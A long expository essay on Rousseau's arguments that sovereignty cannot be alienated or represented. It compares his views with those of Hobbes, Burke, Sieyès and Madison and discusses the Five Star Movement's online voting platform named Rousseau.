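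Rousseau's treatment of property in I.9 supports this reading. The members give their possessions to the community, which returns them as lawful property, so a farmer keeps his field but now has a legal title to it. Rousseau treats liberty in much the same way in II.4. Once the Sovereign has made its general rules, each man "may dispose at will" of whatever goods and liberty they leave him. This liberty is real, but he cannot use it to block a later law.

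II.4 therefore leaves the alienation in place and limits how the Sovereign may use what it has received. The Sovereign may not burden one subject more than another or impose burdens that are useless to the community. The rule about equal burdens is a real restraint, because anyone can see when a law singles someone out. The rule about useless burdens is weaker. Rousseau says the Sovereign cannot even wish to impose them. That may be true of the general will by definition, but it does not protect people whose assembly has made a mistake.

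An assembly under Rousseau's compact may thus claim powers as wide as those of Grotius's king. Rousseau objects to the king because his subjects have no part in using those powers, which is as true under a tyrant as under a ruler who provides for everyone. Rousseau has no objection to the work such a ruler does, and a people that still made its own laws could employ the same man to run its granaries and army, and dismiss him whenever it liked.

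## Why a people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself

Rousseau holds that citizens may employ a ruler and dismiss him, but may not promise to obey whatever he commands. His main argument for this is one paragraph in *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable* (II.1), and it is easier to judge when broken into steps.

1. Sovereignty is the exercise of the general will.
2. One man's will may agree with the general will on some point, but the agreement cannot last, because a particular will tends to partiality and the general will tends to equality.
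3. Even if the two always agreed, they would do so by chance, and nothing could guarantee it.
4. The Sovereign can will what a man wills now. It cannot will in advance whatever he will want tomorrow, because a will cannot bind itself for the future and need not consent to anything that does not serve its own good.
5. A people that promises simply to obey tries to do exactly that. It therefore "dissolves itself and loses what makes it a people". Once it has a master there is no Sovereign, and the body politic has ceased to exist.

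Suppose the man who owns the spades in the village with the well proposes that each villager spend two days a year cleaning it. The villagers can vote for this, and it becomes their law even though he proposed it. If he then asks them to vote that whatever he orders next year shall be law, they have no proposal to want or reject. Rousseau qualifies even the first vote by having the Sovereign say that it wills what this man wills, "or at least what he says he wills", since the voters have only his word for what he wants.

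The argument relies on two different claims. The first is that rulers' wills drift away from the people's. The second is that nobody can will today whatever someone else turns out to want later. Rousseau doesn't distinguish the two, but a reader can accept either and reject the other.

### Whether a ruler's will can stay in agreement

Rousseau calls lasting agreement impossible, but his evidence shows only that it is very unlikely. In III.6 he writes that everything conspires to rob a man set over others of his sense of justice and reason. He complains that royalist writers credit the prince with every virtue a prince ought to have. He thinks we should judge royal government by its incompetent or wicked kings, because a king either comes to the throne that way or becomes so once on it. These are observations about men with power, and a royalist could still point to an exception.

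Rousseau allows that one man's will might always agree with the general will, but says this would be "the effect not of art, but of chance". By art he means deliberate design. No constitution can produce a good king, so a people that gets one has been lucky and cannot count on the next one being good. If an AI were built to agree with the people, its agreement would come from design, which makes it a harder case for Rousseau than any king.

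In *The Sovereign* (I.7) Rousseau claims that an assembly, unlike a ruler, comes with a guarantee. The Sovereign consists entirely of its members, so it cannot wish to hurt them all, and "merely by virtue of what it is, is always what it should be". That is true of the general will by definition, but an actual assembly can be misinformed, frightened or bribed. Rousseau can still reply that voters have to live under the rules they pass and may repeal them, while a ruler may never suffer from his own mistakes. This is a good reason to trust the assembly more, but the difference is one of degree, and an unusually good king might do better than an unusually bad assembly.

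In an earlier draft of the chapter, Rousseau argued that one man's will, put in place of the general will, is superfluous when the two agree and harmful when they differ. But a ruler who agreed with the people would not be superfluous, because he would spare them the meetings, which many citizens would welcome. So if the promise to obey is void even when the ruler is good, the reason must lie in what Rousseau says about willing.

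### Why this promise differs from others

Rousseau writes that "it is absurd for the will to bind itself for the future". At first reading this seems false. Someone who promises on Monday to help a neighbour move house on Saturday has a duty to do it, even if by then he no longer wants to. Rousseau himself relies on promises, since the social compact is one, and in I.7 he lets the body politic make binding agreements with foreigners.

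Rousseau may mean only that promising to do something cannot make us want to do it later. We make promises because we may stop wanting to do what we promised. If sovereignty consists in actually willing, a people that only owes obedience is not exercising it. That is true, but Grotius could agree and reply that the people has given up its sovereignty, as it meant to. Rousseau still has to show that the people owes no obedience.

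In I.7 Rousseau uses a legal maxim that promises made to oneself do not bind. Thomas Hobbes had already explained why in *De Cive* (1642). Anyone who makes a promise to himself can release himself whenever he likes, so he is already free. Both writers conclude that a state is not bound by its own laws. Hobbes reasons that the ruler's will is the will of the state, so the laws do not bind the ruler either. Rousseau applies the same premise to the people and infers that no fundamental law can bind it, including the social contract.

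The maxim does not cover a promise to a ruler, because the ruler is a separate party who can hold the people to its word. Rousseau gives several other arguments for that case in *That the Institution of Government Is Not a Contract* (III.16). Many writers had described government as a contract in which the people agrees to obey and the ruler agrees to command. Rousseau objects that the supreme authority cannot set a superior over itself, that the two parties would have no common judge, and that the ruler would have all the force. He compares the deal to handing a man everything you own and letting him decide how much to return.

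He adds that a contract with named persons is a particular act, so the people cannot make it as Sovereign. It can appoint officials when it acts as a magistrate (III.17), but a magistrate has no lawmaking power to give away. So the people cannot hand its sovereignty to a particular man in either capacity. But the Sovereign might pass a general law that whoever holds the office of king shall make the laws, and the people, acting as magistrate, might then choose the king. To rule this out, Rousseau must show that this law is void even though it names nobody.

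One possible reason is that a promise simply to obey doesn't specify what the promiser must do, as a promise to return a book does. But people sensibly make open promises. Two merchants may agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling before they know what it will be. Their promise covers one dispute, and a court can throw out a ruling that goes beyond it. The people's promise to a ruler has no such limits. Hobbes separates "I give you the right to command what you will" from "I will do whatever you command", and denies that anyone makes the second promise without exceptions. A subject need not kill himself or execute his own father on the ruler's orders. But Hobbes thinks the ruler's right remains absolute, because the ruler can find someone else to carry out the order and may kill those who refuse. A people could therefore give up all its lawmaking without literally promising to do everything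 it is told. Such an open promise is reckless, but its openness does not by itself make it void.

Another possible reason is that nobody can release the people from its promise. If the people can release itself, it has promised very little, and its ruler holds the sort of commission Rousseau describes in III.18, where officials serve until the people chooses otherwise. If only the ruler can release it, he is its superior. So the people cannot be both truly bound and still Sovereign. A defender of absolute monarchy would accept this conclusion, since he wanted the people to have a superior.

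The remaining argument is that the promise destroys the promiser, and I think Rousseau's case depends on it. The promise can't create an obligation if the body that would owe it no longer exists. A Sovereign that submits to another destroys the compact that made it, and "that which is itself nothing can create nothing" (I.7). In III.16 he draws the surprising consequence that for the Sovereign to bind itself to obey a master "would be to return to absolute liberty". The Sovereign's former members become individuals again, with their natural liberty, and none of them owes the master anything.

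This argument has an obvious weakness, which is that a group can make a valid gift as it dissolves itself. If a chess club votes to close and give its boards to the library, the gift is valid because the club existed when it made it. Rousseau could answer that the law of the land upholds the club's gift after it closes, while a sovereign people has no law above it to uphold its gift. In III.18 he says that if all the citizens met and agreed to break the compact, they would break it quite legitimately. So on his view a people may dissolve itself, but it cannot leave its sovereignty to anyone else. A man who wanted to rule the former citizens would have to get each of them to submit separately, and Rousseau has already argued in I.4 that a promise of unlimited obedience does not bind an individual either.

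In his later *Lettres écrites de la Montagne*, Rousseau calls the compact a special kind of contract because it binds the parties without subjecting them to anyone. It leaves them as free as before by giving them only their own will as a rule. From this he infers that sovereignty is inalienable and belongs to all the members. Citizens under this compact owe duties to one another and have no superior. A promise to obey a master would give them a superior, so the two agreements could not both be in force.

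### Constitutions and other ways of binding a people

If a people could not bind itself at all, most constitutions would be hard to justify, because they protect some rules against ordinary majorities. Rousseau seems to rule out all such protections when he writes in III.16 that to limit the supreme authority "is to destroy it."

Holmes opens *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* with Rousseau's line about the will binding itself and goes on to defend constitutions. According to Holmes, later generations that accept an inherited constitution are protecting the procedures by which they deliberate. A people that had to decide how to vote before every vote would never decide anything else. *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, an essay on courts and constitutions, similarly argues that sovereigns must sometimes limit their own freedom of action to achieve what they want. For example, nobody may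 lend to a state that can cancel its debts at will. The essay also describes the opposite danger, overcommitment, which is much closer to what worried Rousseau.

Rousseau was less strict in practice than these sentences suggest. In *Rousseau on Fundamental Law*, Schwartzberg (2003) notes that Rousseau uses entrenched fundamental laws even though he rejects binding the future. Schwartzberg argues that such laws help to constitute the Sovereign, or change how its will operates with respect to morality and justice, but do not constrain that will.

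Rousseau's conclusion in II.1 about promises to obey survives these objections, even if he is quite wrong about constitutions, because it requires much less than he claims. Suppose the villagers decide that changing the rules about the well will take four votes out of five. They have made some future decisions harder, but they will still be the ones deciding. If they promise to do whatever the owner of the spades says, the owner will decide instead.

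### What it means for a people to dissolve

Rousseau thinks that a people that promises simply to obey stops being a body with a will of its own, even though the same inhabitants remain, speaking the same language and paying taxes at the same office. He can call this the end of the people because he uses "people" for the members of such a body. He also rules out a State that has subjects and no Sovereign. In III.13 he says that "subject" and "Sovereign" are correlatives whose meanings combine in the word "citizen". Nobody can be a subject in his sense without being a member of a Sovereign, just as nobody can be a tenant without a landlord.

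Hobbes agrees with the first part of this. In *De Cive* he says that a multitude is many men, each with his own will and judgment, and that we should not attribute any single action to it. It becomes one person only when its members unite. Jakonen, in *Needed but Unwanted*, finds a democratic element here, since the multitude first becomes a people. In the next stage of the contract, Hobbes assigns the people's power to a representative such as a monarch.

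The two philosophers therefore disagree about what can hold a people together. Hobbes thinks a ruler can do it, because his will counts as everyone's. Rousseau thinks a will cannot be transferred, so the promise of obedience that completes Hobbes's state would dissolve the people. This gives a follower of Hobbes no reason to change his mind unless he already accepts that a will cannot be transferred. He will reply that the people still exists and that its will is whatever the king wills.

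Rousseau's claim is about legitimacy as well as identity. In III.10 he describes the legal effects of a government seizing the sovereign power without any promise from the people. The large State dissolves, and a small one forms inside it, made up only of the members of the government. To everyone else it is merely "master and tyrant". Private citizens recover their natural liberty and are "forced, but not bound, to obey". If they obey, they do so from fear or prudence, as they might hand a purse to a robber.

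A people can have sovereignty without exercising it. Suppose a general closes the assembly and rules by force for ten years, then falls, and the citizens return to their old meeting place. It is natural to say that the same people has regained the use of a right it had all along. Rousseau can't easily say this, because he equates having sovereignty with exercising it. If the compact ended when the general took power, the citizens are now a crowd of individuals who need a new unanimous agreement before a majority can bind anyone, and a few objectors could stay out.

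The claim about legitimacy, that the general's orders created no duty to obey, avoids this problem because it can be true whether or not the people outlived his rule. It also covers most of Rousseau's case against absolute rulers. He needs the stronger claim about identity mainly to explain why a people cannot create such a duty by promising to obey.

### When silence counts as consent

Rousseau immediately adds that rulers' commands may still "pass for general wills" as long as the Sovereign is free to oppose them and does not. In that case, he says, universal silence implies the people's consent.

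If a will cannot bind itself for the future, a law that the people passed last year should have no force this year. Rousseau accepts the premise in III.11, where he writes that "yesterday's law is not binding today", but he argues that the law stays in force because the Sovereign continually confirms it by not repealing it. He respects old laws for the same reason, since a bad law would probably have been repealed at one of many chances. Where laws grow weaker with age, he concludes that the legislative power has gone and the State is dead.

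Silence about a ruler's command is a weaker sort of consent than silence about a law, because the people never voted for the command. Treating that silence as consent is also hard to reconcile with III.15, where Rousseau says that a law the people has not ratified in person is void. Perhaps "pass for" means that the command stands for the time being as though the people had willed it, without becoming a law. Rousseau promises in II.1 to explain the matter later, but III.11 deals with laws the people has already made, and he never says exactly how much a ruler may do with only the people's silence as consent.

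For Rousseau, the people's silence counts as consent only if they are free to object. Suppose the man in charge of a village well rations the water every summer. The villagers meet each month and could overrule him, but nobody objects, so his order passes for their will. The next summer he locks the meeting house and issues the same order. Again nobody objects, but this time the order has no authority, because an objection could not have stopped it. A promise to obey would remove this difference, since it would bind the villagers in both summers whether or not they could object.

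Rousseau requires here that the people be free to object and that their silence be universal. Although he does not mention it, it seems to follow that they must also know about the order, since people cannot consent to an order they have never heard of. Their silence therefore does not count as consent to a secret decree.

Even so, silence is poor evidence of what people want. They may approve, they may be waiting for someone else to speak first, or they may have stopped caring. Rousseau writes in III.15 that once anyone asks of the State's affairs "What does it matter to me?", the State may be given up for lost. An indifferent people can be as quiet as a contented one, so silence is most informative when the people are in the habit of objecting.

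Governments can also produce the silence they rely on. Rousseau warns in III.18 that a ruler can hold on to power against the people's wishes without appearing to have usurped it. The ruler forbids assemblies on the pretext of keeping the peace, and then "takes advantage of a silence he does not allow to be broken". He counts everyone who is too frightened to speak as a supporter and punishes those who do speak. He may even stir up disorder himself so that he can point to it. Rousseau's example is the decemvirs, ten magistrates of early Rome who were elected for one year, kept on for a second, and then tried to stay in power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet. Rousseau believed that every government sooner or later usurps the sovereign authority by this easy method.

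Rousseau's own rules somewhat help such a ruler. In III.18 he insists on strict formalities so that nobody mistakes a faction's clamour for the will of the whole people, and in III.13 he treats an assembly as unlawful unless the proper magistrates have summoned it. The officials whom the people might want to oppose could then prevent a lawful assembly by not summoning one. This is why he also wants assemblies on fixed dates that need no summons. A ruler who stopped one of these would openly break the law and could no longer pass off the people's silence as consent.

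Fixed dates for assemblies protect the people from a ruler who tries to keep them from assembling, but they cannot make anyone attend. Rousseau says in III.14 that rulers discourage assemblies with promises as well as obstacles, and that citizens who "love ease more than liberty" do not resist for long. Such citizens can keep the right to object for years without using it, even if they never promise to obey anyone. II.1 does not make clear when they stop being a Sovereign that consents and become a people with a master.

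## Why deputies cannot make law for the people

In III.15 Rousseau denies that deputies can make law, although most modern states make their laws this way. Citizens who find assemblies tiresome can elect deputies to go in their place, but a deputy who votes is exercising his own will. Winning an election does not turn it into the will of the people who elected him, because will, Rousseau writes, is "either the same, or other; there is no intermediate possibility".

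### The same will or another

Suppose the village with the well elects a deputy to make its rules for seven years, and in the third year he decides that everyone must pay for water by the bucket. Even if the villagers would have voted for this charge, he made the decision without them.

The phrase "the same, or other" is ambiguous. If two wills are the same when they want the same things, there are many intermediate possibilities, since a deputy may agree with his electors on eight questions out of ten. Rousseau must mean that a decision is either the people's own act or somebody else's. That is harder to deny, but people often let another person's act count as their own. If a man has his lawyer sign the contract to sell his house, the sale still binds him.

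Rousseau argues in II.1 that nobody can will in advance whatever someone else will want, which is a reason to treat lawmaking differently from the house sale. The seller knows which house he is selling and at what price, and the lawyer adds only a signature. The villagers in effect promised to obey, for seven years, whatever their deputy came to want. The time limit matters more than Rousseau admits, because the villagers can replace the deputy with someone who will repeal the charge. But they have to pay it in the meantime, and the repeal will be the new deputy's decision.

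Under Rousseau's rule, deputies may still draft laws, debate them and recommend them to the people. Urbinati compares them to a travel agent who finds flights and hotels and leaves the customer to choose. She doesn't think this gives citizens much power, because people who can only say yes or no depend on whoever writes the proposal. She argues that Rousseau's deputies could gain more influence than elected representatives, because citizens don't see their work.

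The value of a veto depends on what happens if the people use it. If the well is working, the villagers can reject one plan after another until they get one they like. If the well has collapsed and the deputy offers only one plan to repair it, they will probably approve the plan even if they think it's unfair.

### The English, and citizens who hire substitutes

Rousseau's example of this mistake is the English, who think they are free. He writes that England "is free only during the election of members of parliament", and that once they are seated, "slavery overtakes it, and it is nothing". He adds that the way the English use their short moments of liberty shows that they deserve to lose them. He explained the complaint ten years later in *Considerations on the Government of Poland* (1772), his advice on reforming the Polish constitution. He wrote that the English gave their deputies supreme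 power for seven years without any check on how they used it. In his view, the royal court could not have afforded to buy a new parliament every year, but it found a seven-year parliament well worth the price.

By Rousseau's definitions, the English do not make law even on election day, because choosing particular people is an act of government. When he calls them free during elections, he may mean only that no parliament has authority over them for those few days, but they use that freedom to choose the people who will end it. He also leaves out that most English adults could not vote.

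The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who quotes the passage on England in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), gives another reason why elections decide so little. He imagines a campaign about four issues, with three serious options on the first, four on the second, two on the third and three on the last. A voter could hold any of 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations of views, so it would take 72 candidates to guarantee every voter one who shared all his views. With only a few candidates, most voters have to give up some of their opinions before they vote, which they would not have to do if they voted on each issue separately.

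Rousseau thinks people accept deputies for much the same reasons they hire soldiers. They would "rather serve with their money than with their persons", so they pay troops to fight and name deputies to deliberate while they stay at home. In the end they have "soldiers to enslave their country and representatives to sell it". He blames commerce and the love of comfort above all, and even says that forced labour is less opposed to liberty than taxes are. He also blames bad government, because people stop going to assemblies when they expect the general will not to prevail there. A citizen who stays at home may therefore be judging his chances correctly.

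Rousseau acknowledges that the Greeks could spend their days in the public square partly because "slaves did their work for them". He asks whether liberty can survive only with the help of slavery, and answers that "it may be so". He denies that slavery is legitimate and says he is only explaining why the ancients had no representatives. But modern citizens may miss the assembly because they have to earn a living, rather than out of greed or laziness, and Rousseau never says how they are to find the time.

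### Whom Rousseau is attacking

Rousseau traces representation to feudal government and says that the ancient republics had no word for it. At Rome the tribunes, who spoke for the common people, were sacrosanct, yet they never tried to pass a plebiscite on their own authority. He had been less strict in 1755, when, as Urbinati notes, he still thought a tax legitimate if it had "the consent of the people or its representatives". Geneva may have helped to change his mind. Urbinati cites Rosenblatt's observation that III.15 closely resembles a list of grievances from 1734, in which Genevan citizens said that a people born free would fall into slavery if it could not assemble regularly and approve its taxes.

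Rousseau does not name his philosophical opponent in III.15, but Douglass (2013) argues in *Rousseau's Critique of Representative Sovereignty* that he was answering Hobbes and those who thought like him. In Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a multitude has no common will until its representative acts for it, so unlike an ordinary agent, he has no prior decision to pass on. Its members agree in advance to treat whatever he decides as their own act, so they cannot complain that he has misrepresented them.

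Rousseau's "either the same, or other" is less of a quibble when read as a reply to this. Hobbes needs the ruler's will to belong both to the ruler, who alone formed it, and to the people, who authorised it. Rousseau says it cannot belong to both. A follower of Hobbes will be no more convinced by this than by the argument against promising to obey.

Urbinati also discusses Montesquieu, the French theorist of moderate monarchy. He defended representatives by arguing that most people lack the competence to make laws, and that representatives can legislate for the general interest better than people occupied with their own.

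Douglass argues that Rousseau objected to representative sovereignty on principle, because it violates both the sovereignty of the people and the moral equality of citizens. Many scholars have instead thought that Rousseau's objections were only practical, and that he would have accepted honest deputies who did not sell their votes. Urbinati explains the objection about equality by saying that representation divides a people into those who make the laws and obey them and those who only obey. That division would remain even if every deputy were incorruptible. A defender of parliaments can reply that any citizen may stand for election, but this gives citizens an equal chance of becoming lawmakers rather than an equal share in making the law.

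The text supports Douglass, since Rousseau does not mention corruption, distance or numbers in the sentence about the will. His practical complaints in III.15 explain why peoples end up with representatives, but they would not by themselves show that a good representative's law is void.

### Instructions for Polish deputies

Poland was far too large for its citizens to meet in one assembly, and its laws came from a national diet, whose deputies the nobles elected in local assemblies called dietines. In his *Considerations*, Rousseau did not call the diet's laws void, but he wrote that representatives are "hard to deceive, but easy to corrupt", whereas a legislature made up of all the citizens is "impossible to corrupt, but easy to deceive". He thought corruption the worse evil, because it is possible to enlighten someone who is mistaken but not to restrain someone who is for sale.

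He proposed two remedies. The first was frequent elections, with limits on re-election, so that anyone bribing deputies would have to keep bribing new ones. The second was the imperative mandate, instructions that a deputy must follow when he votes. A committee of the dietine would draft the instructions, and the nobles would debate and approve them before going home. The deputy would take the original, and a signed copy would stay in the archives. When he came back, he would account for his conduct at a special session, and the dietine would decide whether he could ever stand again. He could give his own opinion on a matter nobody had foreseen, provided he did nothing against his electors' express will.

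Once the diet had passed a law, however, the dietines could not protest against it. They could punish deputies who had betrayed them, and "even, if necessary, cut off their heads", but they had to obey the law until the next diet, where they could complain as loudly as they liked.

This is hard to reconcile with III.15, which makes every law void until the people has ratified it in person. In another passage of the *Considerations*, Rousseau writes that by the law of nature no law binds anyone who has not voted for it in person "or at least through representatives". In 1762 he had said that people could not vote for laws through representatives.

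Scholars have explained the difference in several ways. In *Popular Sovereignty but Representative Government*, Marini (1967) thinks that the usual picture misrepresents Rousseau, who combined popular sovereignty with representative government. According to Fralin (1978), in *The Evolution of Rousseau’s View of Representative Government*, Rousseau was ambivalent about representation because he was deeply ambivalent about the political abilities of ordinary citizens. Rousseau's bet in the *Considerations* that there is "more talent in the diet, and more virtue in the dietines" supports this reading. Urbinati reports that Fralin's later book describes the Polish plan as a mixed system, with direct participation in the dietines and representation in the diet.

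Urbinati herself sees no contradiction and thinks Rousseau applied the same principle in Poland as in the book. She takes the "or" in the chapter's title, "Deputies or Representatives", to mean that a state may have either, but nobody can be both. On her reading, a deputy under instructions is a delegate who carries out a commission, as an officer of the government does. The decision is still his electors', so delegation is a kind of direct government.

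Her reading fits the purpose of the instructions, since Rousseau says that the nation sends deputies to declare its will and not to express their private sentiments. But instructions cannot fully replace ratification. Suppose three dietines instruct their deputies on a law with two clauses, one enlarging the army and the other taxing salt. The first dietine wants both clauses, the second wants only the army and the third wants only the tax. Every deputy follows his instructions, and each clause passes by two votes to one. If the dietines then had to vote on the whole law, the second and the third might both reject it. The *Considerations* give them no such vote, so Rousseau kept his principle that deputies must not substitute their own will for the people's but gave up ratification, which was supposed to protect it. The "people" here were only the nobility. Rousseau told the nobles that the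 peasants were "less than nothing" in Poland and ought one day to be free, but that the serfs must first become worthy of liberty.

### Whether a large people can vote on its laws

Rousseau expects readers to call an assembly of the whole people a chimera. He replies in III.12 that people held such assemblies two thousand years earlier and so can hold them again. The last census of the Roman Republic counted 400,000 citizens in the city who could bear arms, yet few weeks passed without an assembly. In the time of the Gracchi, some citizens had to vote from the rooftops.

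Rousseau's example of Rome proves less than he wants, because the census shows how many citizens there were, not how many turned up to vote. By his own figures, the Empire later had more than four million citizens, and most of them could hardly have travelled to Rome for a vote. He seems to lose confidence himself, since he admits at the end of III.15 that the Sovereign can no longer exercise its rights "unless the city is very small". He advised the Poles to reduce their territory or, failing that, to turn their provinces into a federation of small states under common laws.

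Rousseau's rule requires only that citizens vote, and a large population makes voting less difficult than discussion. If 400,000 citizens each spoke for one minute, the debate would last more than nine months without a break, but they could all vote in a day.

Wolff thought that technology had removed even the problem of distance. He proposed, "a good deal more than half in earnest", that every home have a voting machine attached to its television set. The machine would record the voter's thumbprint to prevent double voting and send the vote to a computer in Washington. Each evening all stations would broadcast a debate on the bills before the nation, with background briefings on technical questions. Committees of experts would draft the legislation, and a Public Dissenter would make sure unusual opinions were heard. The nation would vote every Friday, and a simple majority would decide.

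Wolff expected critics to object that the public would pass laws as casually as it follows fashions. He accepted that the first results would be chaotic, but thought people would soon become responsible once they saw that their votes made a difference. He conceded that listening to a debate is much more passive than taking part in one.

A vote from home meets the main demand of III.15, since nobody else's will comes between the citizen and the law. But Rousseau also valued the way a physical assembly suspends the government's authority until the meeting is over, which he says in III.14 makes the humblest citizen as inviolable as the first magistrate. The government keeps its authority when people vote from home. Somebody still has to run the computer, appoint the experts and decide which bills come up on Friday, and Wolff does not say who.

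Wolff did not believe that his machines would make the state legitimate. He argues that a citizen who votes against a law but has to obey it has not prescribed it to himself. Even if he once promised to accept the majority's decisions, that promise is "no more than voluntary slavery". Wolff says that Rousseau's description of the English fits such a citizen equally well. Rousseau's defence is that the outvoted citizen was mistaken about the general will, but this works only if the majority was really trying to find it.

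### The platform named Rousseau

Italy's Five Star Movement tried something similar inside a political party. Beppe Grillo, a comedian, and Gianroberto Casaleggio, a web-marketing entrepreneur, founded it in 2009 to do without the usual intermediaries between citizens and power. Its members first voted online in December 2012, when they chose candidates for parliament on Grillo's blog. In April 2016, a few days after Casaleggio's death, the party launched a separate platform for votes and debates and named it Rousseau. The party was then in opposition, but it won 32.7 per cent of the vote in 2018 and entered government.

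By 2021 the platform had 195,000 certified users, 112,000 of them entitled to vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Rousseau*. The party had held more than 340 consultations, and tens of thousands of people took part in the most important ones. Members chose candidates, ratified expulsions and voted on coalitions. But an analysis published by LSE (2018) found that their involvement had not grown with the party's electoral success. Turnout had been falling since 2014, even as the number of registered users rose.

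The part of the platform closest to Rousseau's concerns was Lex Eletti, where the party's members of parliament had to post their draft bills before introducing them. Registered members had about two months to comment, and the sponsor was then supposed to revise the text. Danilo Toninelli, a member of parliament for the party and later a minister, summed up the method as "citizens decide".

They decided very little. Tronconi and Bailo (2024), in *The other side of platform politics*, collected all 516 bills posted on Lex Eletti between 2013 and 2020, including those from an earlier version on the blog. Over the same period the party's members of parliament signed 1,944 bills, and about three in four never went through the platform. Lex Eletti also excluded the government's bills and took only those from individual members of parliament, which seldom become law in Italy.

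Tronconi and Bailo tested whether the comments had any effect by using a language model to match each sentence of a posted draft with the most similar sentence in the version that reached parliament. Most bills had changed little or not at all, regardless of how much discussion they had received. The method measures how much of a text changed, so it could miss a small amendment with large consequences, such as an added "not". But few members of parliament answered the comments, and members commented less over the years.

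Votes on the party's own affairs had more effect, but the members did not control what they voted on. In *The Impact of Online Participation*, Deseriis and Vittori (2019) compared the platform with that of Podemos, a Spanish party. Tronconi and Bailo report the study's finding that the leaders of both parties usually chose the subject, format and timing of a consultation. Grillo also set aside the result of an online vote to choose his party's candidate for mayor of Genoa.

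Rousseau lets deputies draft the question, so he would have accepted leaders doing the same. But he would have objected to the leaders' control over when members could vote, because the platform had no equivalent of his assemblies on fixed dates.

The members also had to trust the private association that ran the voting platform. Its president, Davide Casaleggio, had inherited his father's company and much of his father's influence. Ballots were not secret, and the database kept a record of every individual vote, according to The Local's *The Five Star voting platform that could thwart Italy’s coalition deal*. In 2017 a student broke into the system several times and published the names, passwords and payment details of members and donors.

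The party and the association eventually fell out. Many of the party's MPs resented Casaleggio's role, and in 2020 a party congress asked for a formal contract defining the association's work. Casaleggio, who did not want the Movement to become an ordinary party, left in June 2021 and took the platform with him. That August the members approved a new statute and elected Giuseppe Conte, a former prime minister, as president with 92.8 per cent of the vote. They again voted online, on a system run by another private company.

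## The first defences of representative government

Rousseau advised the Poles to send their deputies to the diet with binding instructions. Two years later, on 3 November 1774, Edmund Burke refused such instructions in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, addressed to the voters who had just elected him to the British Parliament. Bristol's other new member had promised them that his will would be subservient to theirs. Burke replied that a representative owes his voters his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up to please them.

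### Judging and willing

Burke granted that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he called government and legislation "matters of reason and judgment, and not of inclination". An instructed deputy has to defend a conclusion that voters reached before the debate, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. In Burke's view, Parliament deliberates for one nation with one interest, so the member for Bristol should oppose Bristol when the city wants something that would harm everyone else.

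Burke thus rejects Rousseau's premise that making law is an act of will. Rousseau could accept part of Burke's argument, since his own voters have to judge whether a law conforms to the general will. But he would deny that good judgment gives anyone authority. Similarly, a surgeon may know better than the patient whether to operate but still needs the patient's consent.

Burke's complaint about distance also applies more strongly to instructions than to ratification. If deputies debate a bill, publish their reasons and then put it to the people, the discussion comes before the decision. Burke would still dislike having one set of people deliberate and another decide. He has a point, because voters who were absent when the deputies reached a compromise may reject it without knowing what the alternatives were.

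Burke acted on his principle. According to an editor's note to his speech, he went against Bristol's wishes, notably over Irish trade, and caused so much discontent that he could not have won there in 1780. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which he kept until 1794. So Bristol could deny him its seat, but he went on voting on laws that Bristol had to obey.

### A will that deputies form

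Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a priest who wrote the pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?*, went further than Burke by denying that voters have a common will for their deputies to ignore. The Third Estate of Paris chose him as a deputy in 1789 (introduction to *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès*, 2014). That year the National Assembly debated whether the king should be able to veto its laws. Some members favoured a suspensive veto, which would only delay a law, and described it as an appeal to the people. Sieyès opposed it in a speech on 7 September, printed in *Reprise de la discussion sur l'organisation du pouvoir législatif* (Sillery and Sieyès, 1789).

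Sieyès argued that the states of modern Europe had become "vast workshops", and that most of their citizens had neither the education nor the leisure to make laws. Since they had to obey the law, they were still entitled to an equal part in making it. But they could take that part by entrusting it to people better able to recognise the general interest, handing over the exercise of their rights "without alienating" the rights themselves. This treats lawmaking as a job that some people do for others, and elsewhere Sieyès explicitly compared it to the division of labour.

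Rousseau had noticed the same busy citizens and blamed them for hiring deputies. He would also deny that citizens can keep their sovereignty while others exercise it. Maximilien Robespierre argued similarly in his notes on the draft constitution of 1791, which *Projet de la constitution française de 1791* reproduces. He wrote that the nation delegates public functions but can neither give away nor delegate its power, and that a perpetual delegation amounts to giving it away. This objection is weaker against Sieyès, who wanted to replace a third of the deputies every year and leave constitutional changes to a specially elected convention.

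Sieyès's claim that the citizens agree to be represented is weaker, because nobody had asked them whether they would rather vote on the laws themselves. He infers from their lack of time that most of them want representatives, and then says that the majority's wish binds the rest.

Sieyès's second argument is about how a people comes to have a will. Deputies, he said, meet to propose, listen, change their minds and "form in common a common will", not to count decisions that their districts have already taken. Even in the strictest democracy, he argued, citizens do not settle their opinions at home, bring them to the public square, and go home to start again if no majority appears. He mocked that procedure as a political Charterhouse, after the monasteries where each monk lives in his own cell. He concluded that in a country like France the people can speak and act only through its representatives.

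If Sieyès is right, Rousseau's claim that a will is "either the same, or other" does not apply to deputies, because the people has no will until its deputies form one. Hobbes had said much the same of a king, but Sieyès requires many elected people to reason with one another under a constitution they cannot alter.

Rousseau's best answer is that Sieyès has shown only that a common will needs a meeting. In Sieyès's example of a strict democracy, the citizens form a common will without any deputies. Citizens of a large country could also form one by voting on a bill after their deputies had discussed it. Sieyès rejected this because he feared that France would break up into countless small democracies. Its five or six million active citizens, spread over 25,000 square leagues, could not assemble. If they voted in thousands of separate meetings, each would hear only its own debate, which is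 closer to the Charterhouse than to Rousseau's assembly. Rousseau would say that France was too big to be free, which is consistent with his view but does not help the French.

Sieyès did make one argument that favours ratification. He told the Assembly that the right to prevent a law hardly differs from the right to make one, because a minister with a veto could have friendly deputies propose the laws he wanted and then block all the others. By the same reasoning, a people whose approval was required for every law would be making law, as long as it could also get its own proposals onto the agenda. The Assembly gave the king a suspensive veto four days later, by 673 votes to 325.

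### Factions in a large republic

Burke and Sieyès expected deputies to find a single national interest, but James Madison, defending the proposed Constitution of the United States, expected them to arrive with competing interests. *The Federalist 10*, which he published in November 1787, defines a faction as any group of citizens, even a majority, united by a shared passion or interest that goes against other people's rights or the lasting interests of the community. Madison argued that nobody can remove the causes of faction without abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests. He thought voting would defeat a minority faction but could give a majority faction what it wants.

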